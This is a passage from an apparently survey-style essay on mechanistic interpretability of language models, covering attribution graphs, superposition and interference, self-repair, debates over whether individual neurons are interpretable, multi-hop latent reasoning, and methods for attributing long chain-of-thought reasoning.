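Much of a graph may also have nothing to do with the question a researcher is asking. Lindsey and colleagues describe a large fraction of the active features and connections as "boring". In a graph of an addition, many features indicate only that the prompt is about numbers, or promote numbers in general. These features are necessary, but they don't determine which number the model gives. A graph could trace 90% of the influence on an answer to such features and leave the calculation in the error nodes. A score based on the logit difference between the right answer and a plausible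 wrong one might reduce this problem.

A pathway's share of the influence can also be a poor guide to its importance. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a trained bias towards recommending chocolate in recipes, and asked it for the best soup ingredient. Features for general recipe contexts provided most of the support for "chocolate", and the pathway from features representing the bias was weak. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

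### Higher scores in longer conversations

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) found that both scores rise with conversation length. They built graphs for 300 conversations with two, four or six turns, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. To keep the graphs small, they had each node represent a feature's activity over a whole turn instead of a single token, and they covered only four of the model's layers.

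Longer conversations are unlikely to be easier to understand, and the researchers suggest two less encouraging explanations, neither of which they have tested. A longer conversation may spread the computation over more feature nodes, or it may reduce the share of influence that comes directly from the tokens.

As conversations got longer, the graphs assigned more of the influence to features but predicted the effects of those features less accurately. The researchers tested the predictions by strengthening one feature throughout a turn, measuring the effect on a later feature, and comparing it with the strength of the connection in the graph. Nearly all the predicted effects had the right sign, but the test covered only the 40 strongest connections in each graph. Accuracy probably declined because the graph uses a linear approximation, which omits interactions that accumulate over longer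 text.

Der and colleagues also compared features trained on the average activity of a turn with ordinary features trained on single tokens. The ordinary features had higher completeness and replacement scores, but their graph made less sense for a 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense. It led back to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which had no sensible connection to the output, while the graph of turn-averaged features led back to jailbreak attempts and earlier discussion of nuclear weapons. This is one hand-picked conversation, and a plausible explanation is not necessarily correct.

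## Superposition and distributed computation as causes

Some tasks may be harder to explain because they use more of the model at once. A task that activates hundreds of features together, or divides its work among thousands of neurons, should be much harder to trace than one that needs a few features handled by a few parts. This hypothesis combines superposition with distributed computation, in which a result depends on many units that each contribute a little. The two can occur separately. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network distributed its computation without needing many features, since most of its 512 neurons worked on just five frequencies.

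### Storing more features than dimensions

The standard theory comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features, x, through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were features, and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx

rebuilt x = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

When features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the most important ones, about as many as there were dimensions. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between them. For example, five features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon.

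With the pentagon, the output correctly shows which feature is active when there is only one, but it can be wrong when there are two. Suppose b is −0.31 for every feature, and one feature is active at strength 1. Its two neighbours each receive 0.31 from it, and the other two features each receive −0.81. After adding b and replacing negative numbers with zero, all four come out as 0, and the active feature comes out as 0.69. Now suppose two features that aren't neighbours are both active at strength 1. Each totals 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so both come out as 0. The feature between them comes out as 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so it appears active although it was absent.

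A network can also compute with features stored this way. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a limited case and suggested that real models may be noisily simulating much larger networks in which each feature has its own unit. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) calculated how much larger. They showed that one layer with about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, can approximately detect whether both features are active in every pair among m features, if few features are active at once. For 1,000 features, this gives 100 neurons for roughly 500,000 pairs. The omitted factors would raise the number of neurons, but each would still have to help detect many pairs, so labelling neurons one at a time would reveal very little. They also showed that a deep network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about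 d^1.5.

These are constructions, so they show what a network could do rather than what training produces.

### Estimating the interference

A simple estimate shows how the noise grows. Suppose k features are active at strength 1, each in a random direction in d dimensions. To read feature i, take the dot product of the activity with that feature's direction rᵢ:

reading = 1 + sum over the other active features j of (rᵢ · rⱼ)

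Each dot product between random directions averages 0 and has a variance of about 1/d. The k − 1 unwanted terms therefore add noise with a standard deviation of about

√((k − 1)/d)

With 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.09 for 10 active features and 0.45 for 200. The last column of the table shows what happens if a researcher checks 100,000 absent features and counts any with a reading above 0.5 as active.

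| Active features (k) | Noise on each reading | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.22 | about 1,300 |
| 200 | 0.45 | about 13,000 |

On these assumptions, a researcher could easily read the features in a task with 10 active, but not in one with 200. However, the model has to recover the same features from the same activity. If it performs the second task reliably, something must be limiting the noise. Features that often occur together may be at right angles, for example, or later layers may remove errors. A researcher who knew how the noise was limited could use the same method. Real models also have more dimensions, which reduces the noise. With 4,096, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the noise for 200 features falls to 0.22.

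Researchers would need to know k for each domain to compare domains with this estimate, and nobody has a reliable way to count it. Zhuo and colleagues' four dictionaries for the same model differed only in how the team trained them, yet their averages ranged from 289 to 452 active features per token. None of the controlled comparisons between tasks measured k.

### Backup parts and self-repair

Redundancy can produce some of the same effects as superposition. If two readable pathways perform the same computation, switching one off may change very little. A researcher could then conclude that the pathway doesn't matter, or that the computation is spread across too many components to trace.

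The best-known example is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that had contributed little partly compensated. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and would be an obvious reason for a model to develop backups.

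Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair was widespread but incomplete, and it varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Some of it came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head can make the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Some also came from a few neurons that normally cancel part of the head's contribution and cancel less when the head is missing. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has a true backup for the head.

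*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* explains why the usual search methods handle redundancy badly. Most rely on noising alone, which has trouble with OR gates because either input is enough to activate the gate. A search that deletes connections one by one will discard whichever input it tests first and keep the other. Methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's effect separately can miss both.

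A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still be incomplete. The smallest circuit with perfect faithfulness contains every connection of the AND gates, which need all their inputs, and of the ADDER gates, whose inputs add up, but only one of each OR gate's connections. In tests on GPT-2 Small, circuits found by combining noising with denoising were about as faithful as equally large circuits found by noising alone, but removing them did more damage. The combined method also gave more stable results. On name completion, for example, 1,000-connection circuits from repeated runs of one search method differed by about 90 more connections with noising alone than with the combined method.

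In the name-completion circuit, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, and AND gates joined components with different functions. Backups that do the same job add little to the length of an explanation once a researcher has found them, but finding them can require testing many combinations of components. Gemma-2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP layers, which form 27,261 pairs and about 2.1 million groups of three, and its neurons form far more.

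The paper covers three short tasks, and the proportions of the three gate types depended heavily on the search method, so it doesn't show that some domains have more redundancy than others. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which fits the additive account of factual recall.

### The claim that superposition was a misdiagnosis

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the theory of superposition in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped produce some of the early evidence for the theory, including the circuit that introduced the idea. He argues that he and others misread that evidence.

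Much of the evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer contained almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. In the original superposition circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover, but Cammarata says no later neuron uses the combination.

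His retraining experiment is a better test. When he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space forces networks to pack unrelated features together, the small versions should have had more neurons that each had several unrelated meanings. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence against arbitrary packing in that family of image networks, although it depends on his judgement of which meanings are related.

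For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activation. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning grows by small steps. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

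Earlier results were much lower. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but the standard has also changed. Cammarata says the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what an auditor regards as "one thing". He advises against relying on any single score.

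### Testing the claim on neurons

In Goodfire's more systematic companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the team kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

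They then traced what activates each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output. Most neurons had either one computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested whether the descriptions predicted its behaviour:

- A second model used a description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
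- Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- Agents could write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last two tests are more impressive than the 95% figure, because it may be easy to tell text that strongly activates a neuron from random text. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage out of 100, and its description is right 95% of the time about passages of both kinds. In 10,000 passages, the description would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 16% of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron.

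Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If this holds widely, researchers won't need a new dictionary for every layer.

Their reading tool, the J-lens, averages how a change in the model's activity affects its later output over many positions in text. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy estimates that corrupt the average, and introduced a version that discards many of them. The J-lens also gives meanings as words, so it may be poorly suited to a quantity with no obvious word, like the character count that Claude uses to break lines.

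### Does a clean neuron rule out superposition?

Superposition differs from neuron polysemanticity, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, two neurons can represent two features, where the first feature activates both neurons equally and the second activates one neuron positively and the other negatively. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the features are not in superposition because there are only as many features as dimensions.

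The residual stream can be in superposition even if each neuron has one clear meaning. Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If the neurons' meanings are largely independent, the stream contains far more features than dimensions. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons use roughly the same coordinates in most layers, which makes this more likely because it means the layers don't each use the space for a different purpose. Later attention heads and neurons then have to extract the features they use from the mixture.

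The 2026 results therefore weaken the case that neurons are too tangled to interpret, but they don't show that the residual stream is free of superposition or settle whether important information lies in combinations of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers may have combined weak signals that no selected neuron carried alone. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question.

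### What the weak activations do

A 2.9% rise in loss may matter more than it sounds. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that an SAE that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit. The same reasoning applies to deleting activations. On the illustrative scaling curve used earlier for SAEs, a 2.9% higher loss corresponds to training with about 56% of the compute.

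The 7.8% figure also leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons that the Goodfire rule kept rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss, so the model is still sparse, but less so than when the shared expert is ignored.

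inneratom-ai raised another doubt about mixture-of-experts models. A neuron in an expert sees only the tokens that the router sends there, which can make it look more selective than it is. In two such models, grouping tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

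What matters most for comparing domains is whether the deleted activations are equally unimportant everywhere. Reasoning may be an exception, since Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring it with "double-negative" activations. A neuron in this kind of model multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are different weighted sums of the neuron's input. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged but never falls below about −0.28. If g and u are both negative, the activation is positive but usually small, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will tend to delete it. If reasoning relies on many such activations, the rule could harm performance on reasoning much more than on ordinary text, even if average loss rises only slightly.

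*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2026) provides direct evidence of such a difference. The researchers took a small set of neurons whose outputs are distributed very differently from a bell curve, and set only their negative pre-activations (inputs to the nonlinear step) to zero. This sharply reduced the model's performance on two grammar tests. They then did the same to many more of the other neurons, enough to cause an equal loss of predictive accuracy on ordinary text. The model kept most of its performance on grammar, but its performance on other benchmarks fell further than in the first experiment.

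Two changes that did the same average damage therefore harmed different abilities. A single figure such as 2.9% can't show that a sparsified model is equally good at grammar, arithmetic and code, and an explanation that ignores the deleted activity might be nearly complete for one of them and badly incomplete for another. But needing unusual activations doesn't by itself make a domain hard to explain. Grammar depends on them, yet Arora and colleagues found that a small circuit of MLP neurons was enough to control subject-verb agreement.

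The choice of text matters for similar reasons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should be judged by its predictions in unfamiliar situations, and suggests trying Goodfire's methods on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Several of these resemble the cases that matter in instruction following and refusal. testingthewaters also usefully proposes that an explanation should, at a minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

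*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reviews evidence that several popular methods, including SAEs and some causal analyses, produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Cammarata's 90% would therefore be more informative alongside the same auditors' figure for a random network. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline, but this only tests whether neurons are special within a trained model.

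### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

If Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, a researcher would have a good list of parts but would still need to explain how they work together. In Google DeepMind's athlete study, for example, the team found a neuron that helps to identify baseball players but could not explain how the early layers turn a name into a sport.

The number of parts is itself an obstacle to explanation. According to inneratom-ai's measurements, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 needs about 187,000 active neurons per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Describing each neuron in 20 words would take about 3.7 million words for a single token. Most of those neurons would be irrelevant to any particular question, so explanations of narrow behaviours can be far shorter, as the agreement circuit shows.

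Other researchers' reactions reflect this gap. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. These are expert opinions rather than test results, and there is no agreed way to calculate Hilton's percentage.

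Goodfire also has a financial interest in the outcome, because it sells interpretability tools. The podcast Latent Space reports that the company raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (The Information, 2026) reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's financial interest is a reason to want independent replication, but not a reason to dismiss the results. The sparsity measurements are easy to repeat on open models, as inneratom-ai has shown. The 90% estimate depends more on human judgement, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

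### General difficulty or differences between domains?

Superposition, where it occurs, affects the whole model. Arithmetic, facts and instructions pass through the same residual stream, so crowding there would make all of them harder to explain. Superposition could account for why some domains resist explanation more than others only if those domains activate more features at once, use more crowded parts of the model, or depend more on weak activations. Apart from the grammar experiment, there is almost no direct evidence on any of these possibilities.

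OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers offer an indirect test, because their training discouraged them from spreading concepts over many channels. If superposition were the main reason some tasks resist explanation, the differences between tasks should have largely disappeared in these models. But Gao and colleagues could explain almost completely how a model closes a string with the right quote, and only partly how it tracks a variable's type. The test is imperfect, since it involves very few tasks and sparse weights don't guarantee that features stop sharing units, but it suggests that superposition makes every task harder to explain and that something else accounts for the differences between tasks.

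Distributed computation seems to be a serious obstacle to explanation mainly when the parts' contributions follow no common rule. The number of parts alone doesn't separate the domains that resist explanation from those that don't. In the modular addition network, 433 neurons follow the same simple formula with different frequencies and shifts, so one equation describes them all. Claude's character count depends on several attention heads, none of which could produce it alone, yet Gurnee and colleagues could describe their sum as a curve. The neurons that store facts are also numerous, but there is no known formula for what one neuron contributes given what the others do.

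A more direct test would be to delete weak activations gradually and measure the loss of accuracy separately for arithmetic, recall, code and instruction following, on predictions the model makes with equal confidence. If the domains that resist explanation lost accuracy much sooner than the others, that would support the hypothesis. If all four declined together, superposition and weak, distributed signals would be better regarded as a general obstacle to explaining these models.

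## Multi-step dependencies as a cause

Some domains might resist explanation more than others because their tasks take more steps. Closing a string with the matching quotation mark takes a model two or three steps, while working out what a program prints may take dozens. Each additional step is another place where an explanation can miss something, so the explanation of a long chain could be poor even if the explanation of each step is good.

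### How gaps compound

Suppose an explanation predicts the result of each step correctly on 90% of prompts, where 0% would mean it predicted nothing. If its misses at different steps are independent, the share of prompts on which it follows an eight-step chain to the end is

0.9⁸ = 0.43

The 43% figure depends heavily on the assumption that misses at different steps are independent. They may instead fall on the same prompts, such as those with rare names that a dictionary has no features for, in which case the explanation fails on that 10% at every step and still covers the other 90%. If no prompt causes more than one miss, the misses add up to 80% of prompts, and the explanation covers the whole chain for only 20%.

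Parallel paths also make the 43% estimate unreliable. A model may reach the same answer by a second route, sometimes through backup components. If an explanation includes both routes, it can fail to trace one and still predict the right answer, so 43% is too low. But an explanation that includes only one route will wrongly predict that breaking that route changes the answer, so 43% may be too high for predicting the effects of interventions.

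### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues found both a chain and a shortcut when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals, and these combine with the Texas features to raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also has a connection from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin", which bypasses Texas.

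The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave words that weren't capitals. The two branches therefore have largely separate functions.

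If the answer depends on a Texas step, replacing Texas with another state should change it. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", California's capital.

The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut should still have favoured "Austin", but the path through the state overrode it. This is strong evidence that the state step can control the answer. It doesn't show how much each path normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. Some swaps, all to places that aren't US states, needed stronger activation.

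### How often models complete both hops

Researchers call each lookup in such a question a hop, and the unstated middle item, here Texas, the bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for both hops in three Llama 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

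The test of the first hop compared a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition" with one about a different singer's song, "Thriller". Naming "Superstition" increased the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder in about 70% of such comparisons. The test of the second hop artificially increased that recall, which moved the model's answer closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together about 40% of the time.

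Each measure could rise or fall by chance, so the baseline is 50% for one hop and 25% for both. If the hops were independent, evidence for both would appear in about 42% of cases, the product of their separate rates, which is close to the observed 40%. Results varied widely by prompt type, though. For up to 23% of types, the evidence for a hop or for the full path appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

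Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, investigated why the second hop fails. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they removed questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". They then inserted activity from each layer into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the activity represents.

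The bridge usually became readable in early layers, at the end of the phrase that describes it. The answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the prompt. This order suggests how the second hop could fail. If the model identifies John Lennon only after the layers that store facts about him, it can't go back and use them.

Biran and colleagues tested this idea with "back-patching". They took a vector from a later layer and inserted it into an earlier layer at the same position, so that the model processed it through the layers in between a second time. They applied this to questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly when asked separately.

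| Model | Layers | Average layer where the bridge is first readable, right answers | Same, wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching could repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41–42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32–36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39–47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62–63% |

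The repair rates support the idea that late layers lack something the second hop needs. But a repair counted if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some repairs may have happened by chance. A late bridge also can't be the whole explanation, because in two of the six models the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

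Later work on small models describes the failure more exactly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but combined only some of them into two-hop questions. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been used in such combinations, but failed throughout training if it had appeared only on its own.

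The model fails on some combinations because single-fact questions don't teach its upper layers to look up those facts from a bridge entity. When a question asks for one fact, the lower layers already produce the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into output. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear map reproduced this conversion almost perfectly. When they made the model run the same four layers twice, it could handle all the combinations.

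Larger models have a related weakness in combining facts. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch correctly answered direct questions about birth years at least 99.1% of the time. On a two-hop version, only 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens reached about 50%, and most models scored near chance. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger models' advantage.

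The most capable models do better. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and had them answer immediately, without written reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while OpenAI's older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off written reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround that may have affected its scores.

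These scores fall faster than they would if the hops were independent and equally hard. In that case, 60% on two hops would mean about 77% per hop, which would give 46% on three hops and 36% on four. Later hops therefore seem harder, as they would be if the model were running out of suitable layers. The length of the chain alone doesn't explain the decline, because Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the two- and three-hop questions and over 75% of the four-hop questions when Greenblatt put tables of the facts in the prompt and repeated the problem. The difficulty seems to come from recalling facts from the weights late in the network.

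### Steps in the question and steps in the model

A model doesn't necessarily answer a four-hop question in four steps. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge (the intermediate answer) was first readable at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions, the final answer was readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6.

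Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, and that later attention layers select among them. This resembles the additive account of single facts. Readings of early activity are noisy, but the order in the four-hop case remained after they filtered the data. An explanation with one stage per hop would be wrong about this mechanism even if every bridge in it were correct.

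The number of steps explains some of the differences between domains. In the study of short Python programs, models reached and gave a usable answer far less often as the depth of function calls increased. But Google DeepMind's team couldn't explain how a model names an athlete's sport, even though the task takes only one step. Claude's line breaking takes several steps and has one of the most detailed explanations of any behaviour in a production model.

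A better predictor may be whether researchers know what result to look for at each step. The character count and Texas are two such results, but the early layers that turn a name into a sport seem to have none.

### Reasoning written over thousands of tokens

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces each token in a separate pass through the network, and that token becomes part of the input for later passes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, with an average length of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

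Circuits for single tokens don't together explain such a text. A graph for the final answer takes all the earlier tokens as given, although the model wrote most of them, and may trace the answer only to the same number in the previous sentence. Explaining that number needs another graph, and so on. At two hours of human effort per graph, 4,208 graphs would take about four working years. The model also chooses each token partly at random, so even a complete set of graphs would explain one sample but not why the model usually reaches that answer.

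The compounding model badly understates what is possible at this length, because researchers can delete or reword many sentences with little effect on accuracy. With 99.9% coverage per token and independent misses, the model implies that an explanation would follow all 4,208 tokens only 1.5% of the time. Finding the parts of the text that matter is more useful than trying to follow every token.

### Resampling whole sentences

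Bogdan and colleagues measured a sentence's importance by having the model continue from just before it 100 times, and 100 times from just after it. They then compared the final answers:

importance = D(answers after a different sentence, answers after the original sentence)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The comparison includes only replacement sentences whose meaning differs enough from the original, since a paraphrase would show little about whether the original mattered.

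In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the answer is 19. Expected accuracy falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal.

An older method, which forces the model to answer after each sentence, misses this turning point because at sentence 13 the model has decided on the conversion but hasn't done it yet. Across the 20 texts, forced answers made calculation sentences look most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step.

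Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often the planning and checking ones. The attention a sentence received from these heads had an average rank correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling. The effects of blocking attention to a sentence had a correlation of 0.20 with the resampling effects, or 0.34 for sentences close together. These correlations are positive but weak, and a sentence's position in the text may affect how much attention it gets.

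Resampling is the most direct of these tests because it changes the text and observes the outcome. It takes a lot of computation, up to 14,400 continuations for a text of average length, and the study covers only ten maths problems. It can identify the sentence that changed the outcome but not the parts of the model that produced it, so by itself it doesn't give a mechanistic explanation.

### Following importance back to the prompt

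Attribution methods estimate how much each earlier token contributed to a model's answer. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that written reasoning disrupts these methods. When Qwen-3 8B answered retrieval questions directly, a standard method placed 26% of the key prompt tokens in the top tenth of its ranking. When the model reasoned first, this fell to 9%, about what a random ranking would achieve. The method assigned over 90% of the importance to the reasoning tokens.

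Their method, FlashTrace, makes a second pass. It first divides the answer's importance between the prompt and the reasoning. It then treats the important reasoning tokens as a new target and traces them back in turn:

total importance of a prompt token = direct importance + (share held by the reasoning × importance to the reasoning)

If 10% of the answer's importance goes directly to the prompt and the other 90% to the reasoning, and 40% of the reasoning's importance traces back to the prompt, then the prompt's total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 46%. FlashTrace also processes a whole span of tokens at once. For 5,000 generated tokens, it took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative.

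The benefit depended on the task. The table shows the share of key prompt tokens that each method placed in its top tenth.

| Task | FlashTrace | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking, 4 hops | 76% | 25% |
| Variable tracking, 6 hops | 66% | 20% |
| Variable tracking, 10 hops | 51% | 17% |
| Questions that combine facts from several passages | 38% | 34% |

FlashTrace's decline on variable tracking fits the compounding model well. A score of 75.5% on four hops implies 93.2% per hop, which predicts 66% for six hops and 50% for ten. Three points are too few to establish a rule, and the decline may partly reflect that longer chains have more key tokens to fit into the top tenth. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that explanations get worse as chains get longer.

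On maths problems, FlashTrace did only slightly better than the best alternative, scoring 0.348 against 0.354. Pan and colleagues removed the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how much of the output's probability remained, so lower scores are better.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow every path through the reasoning, usually treating each sentence as a unit. They add up the paths as Anthropic's graph scores do, but use pieces of text instead of features. This improved the scores of existing methods by up to 40% on average. They describe the result as a simplified model of influence between pieces of text, rather than an account of the network's internal computation.

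Both methods discard negative influence, so they can't represent one sentence overriding another. This is a serious limitation for reasoning that corrects itself. In the binary-digit problem, for example, the model eventually writes that leading zeros don't count, which works against its earlier answer of 20. Resampling suggests that such sentences are among the most important.

### Whether written steps help

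When a model writes out its steps, some parts of a task become easier to explain. For example, a two-hop question becomes two one-hop questions. The model reads the bridge entity back as text, so the second lookup can use the early layers again. The written result also gives researchers a specific token to explain.

This advantage is smaller when hidden results are already readable. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, filler such as rows of dots between a question and its answer. The filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, so the model was using those positions to calculate. The researchers converted the activity there into candidate words and numbers, and a language model picked out the likely intermediate results. This method recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate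 results across four kinds of task.

The same approach located errors. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, both numbers were usually present in its activity but their sum was missing. These readings give only a partial account of the mechanism. Transplanting the filler activity from one question into another produced the first question's answer only 13% of the time for questions involving one recalled fact, and 6% of the time for equations. Brauer and colleagues also chose tasks with clear intermediate values, so they knew what a correct reading would be.

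Long written reasoning is harder to explain than these short tasks because it runs to thousands of tokens, can take a different route in each sample, and may leave out some of the computation behind the answer. The choice of what to do next can also matter more than any calculation. In the binary-digit problem, once the model had decided to convert to decimal, the rest was routine arithmetic that researchers could study one step at a time. The decision to convert is much harder to explain, for the same reasons that a model's choice of algorithm is hard to explain when it writes code.

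## Limits on how short an explanation can be

Better tools might overcome the difficulties of superposition and long chains of steps. But no tool can make an explanation shorter than the information it has to contain, so a domain whose answers follow no rule would resist short explanation whatever method researchers used.

### Formulas and lists

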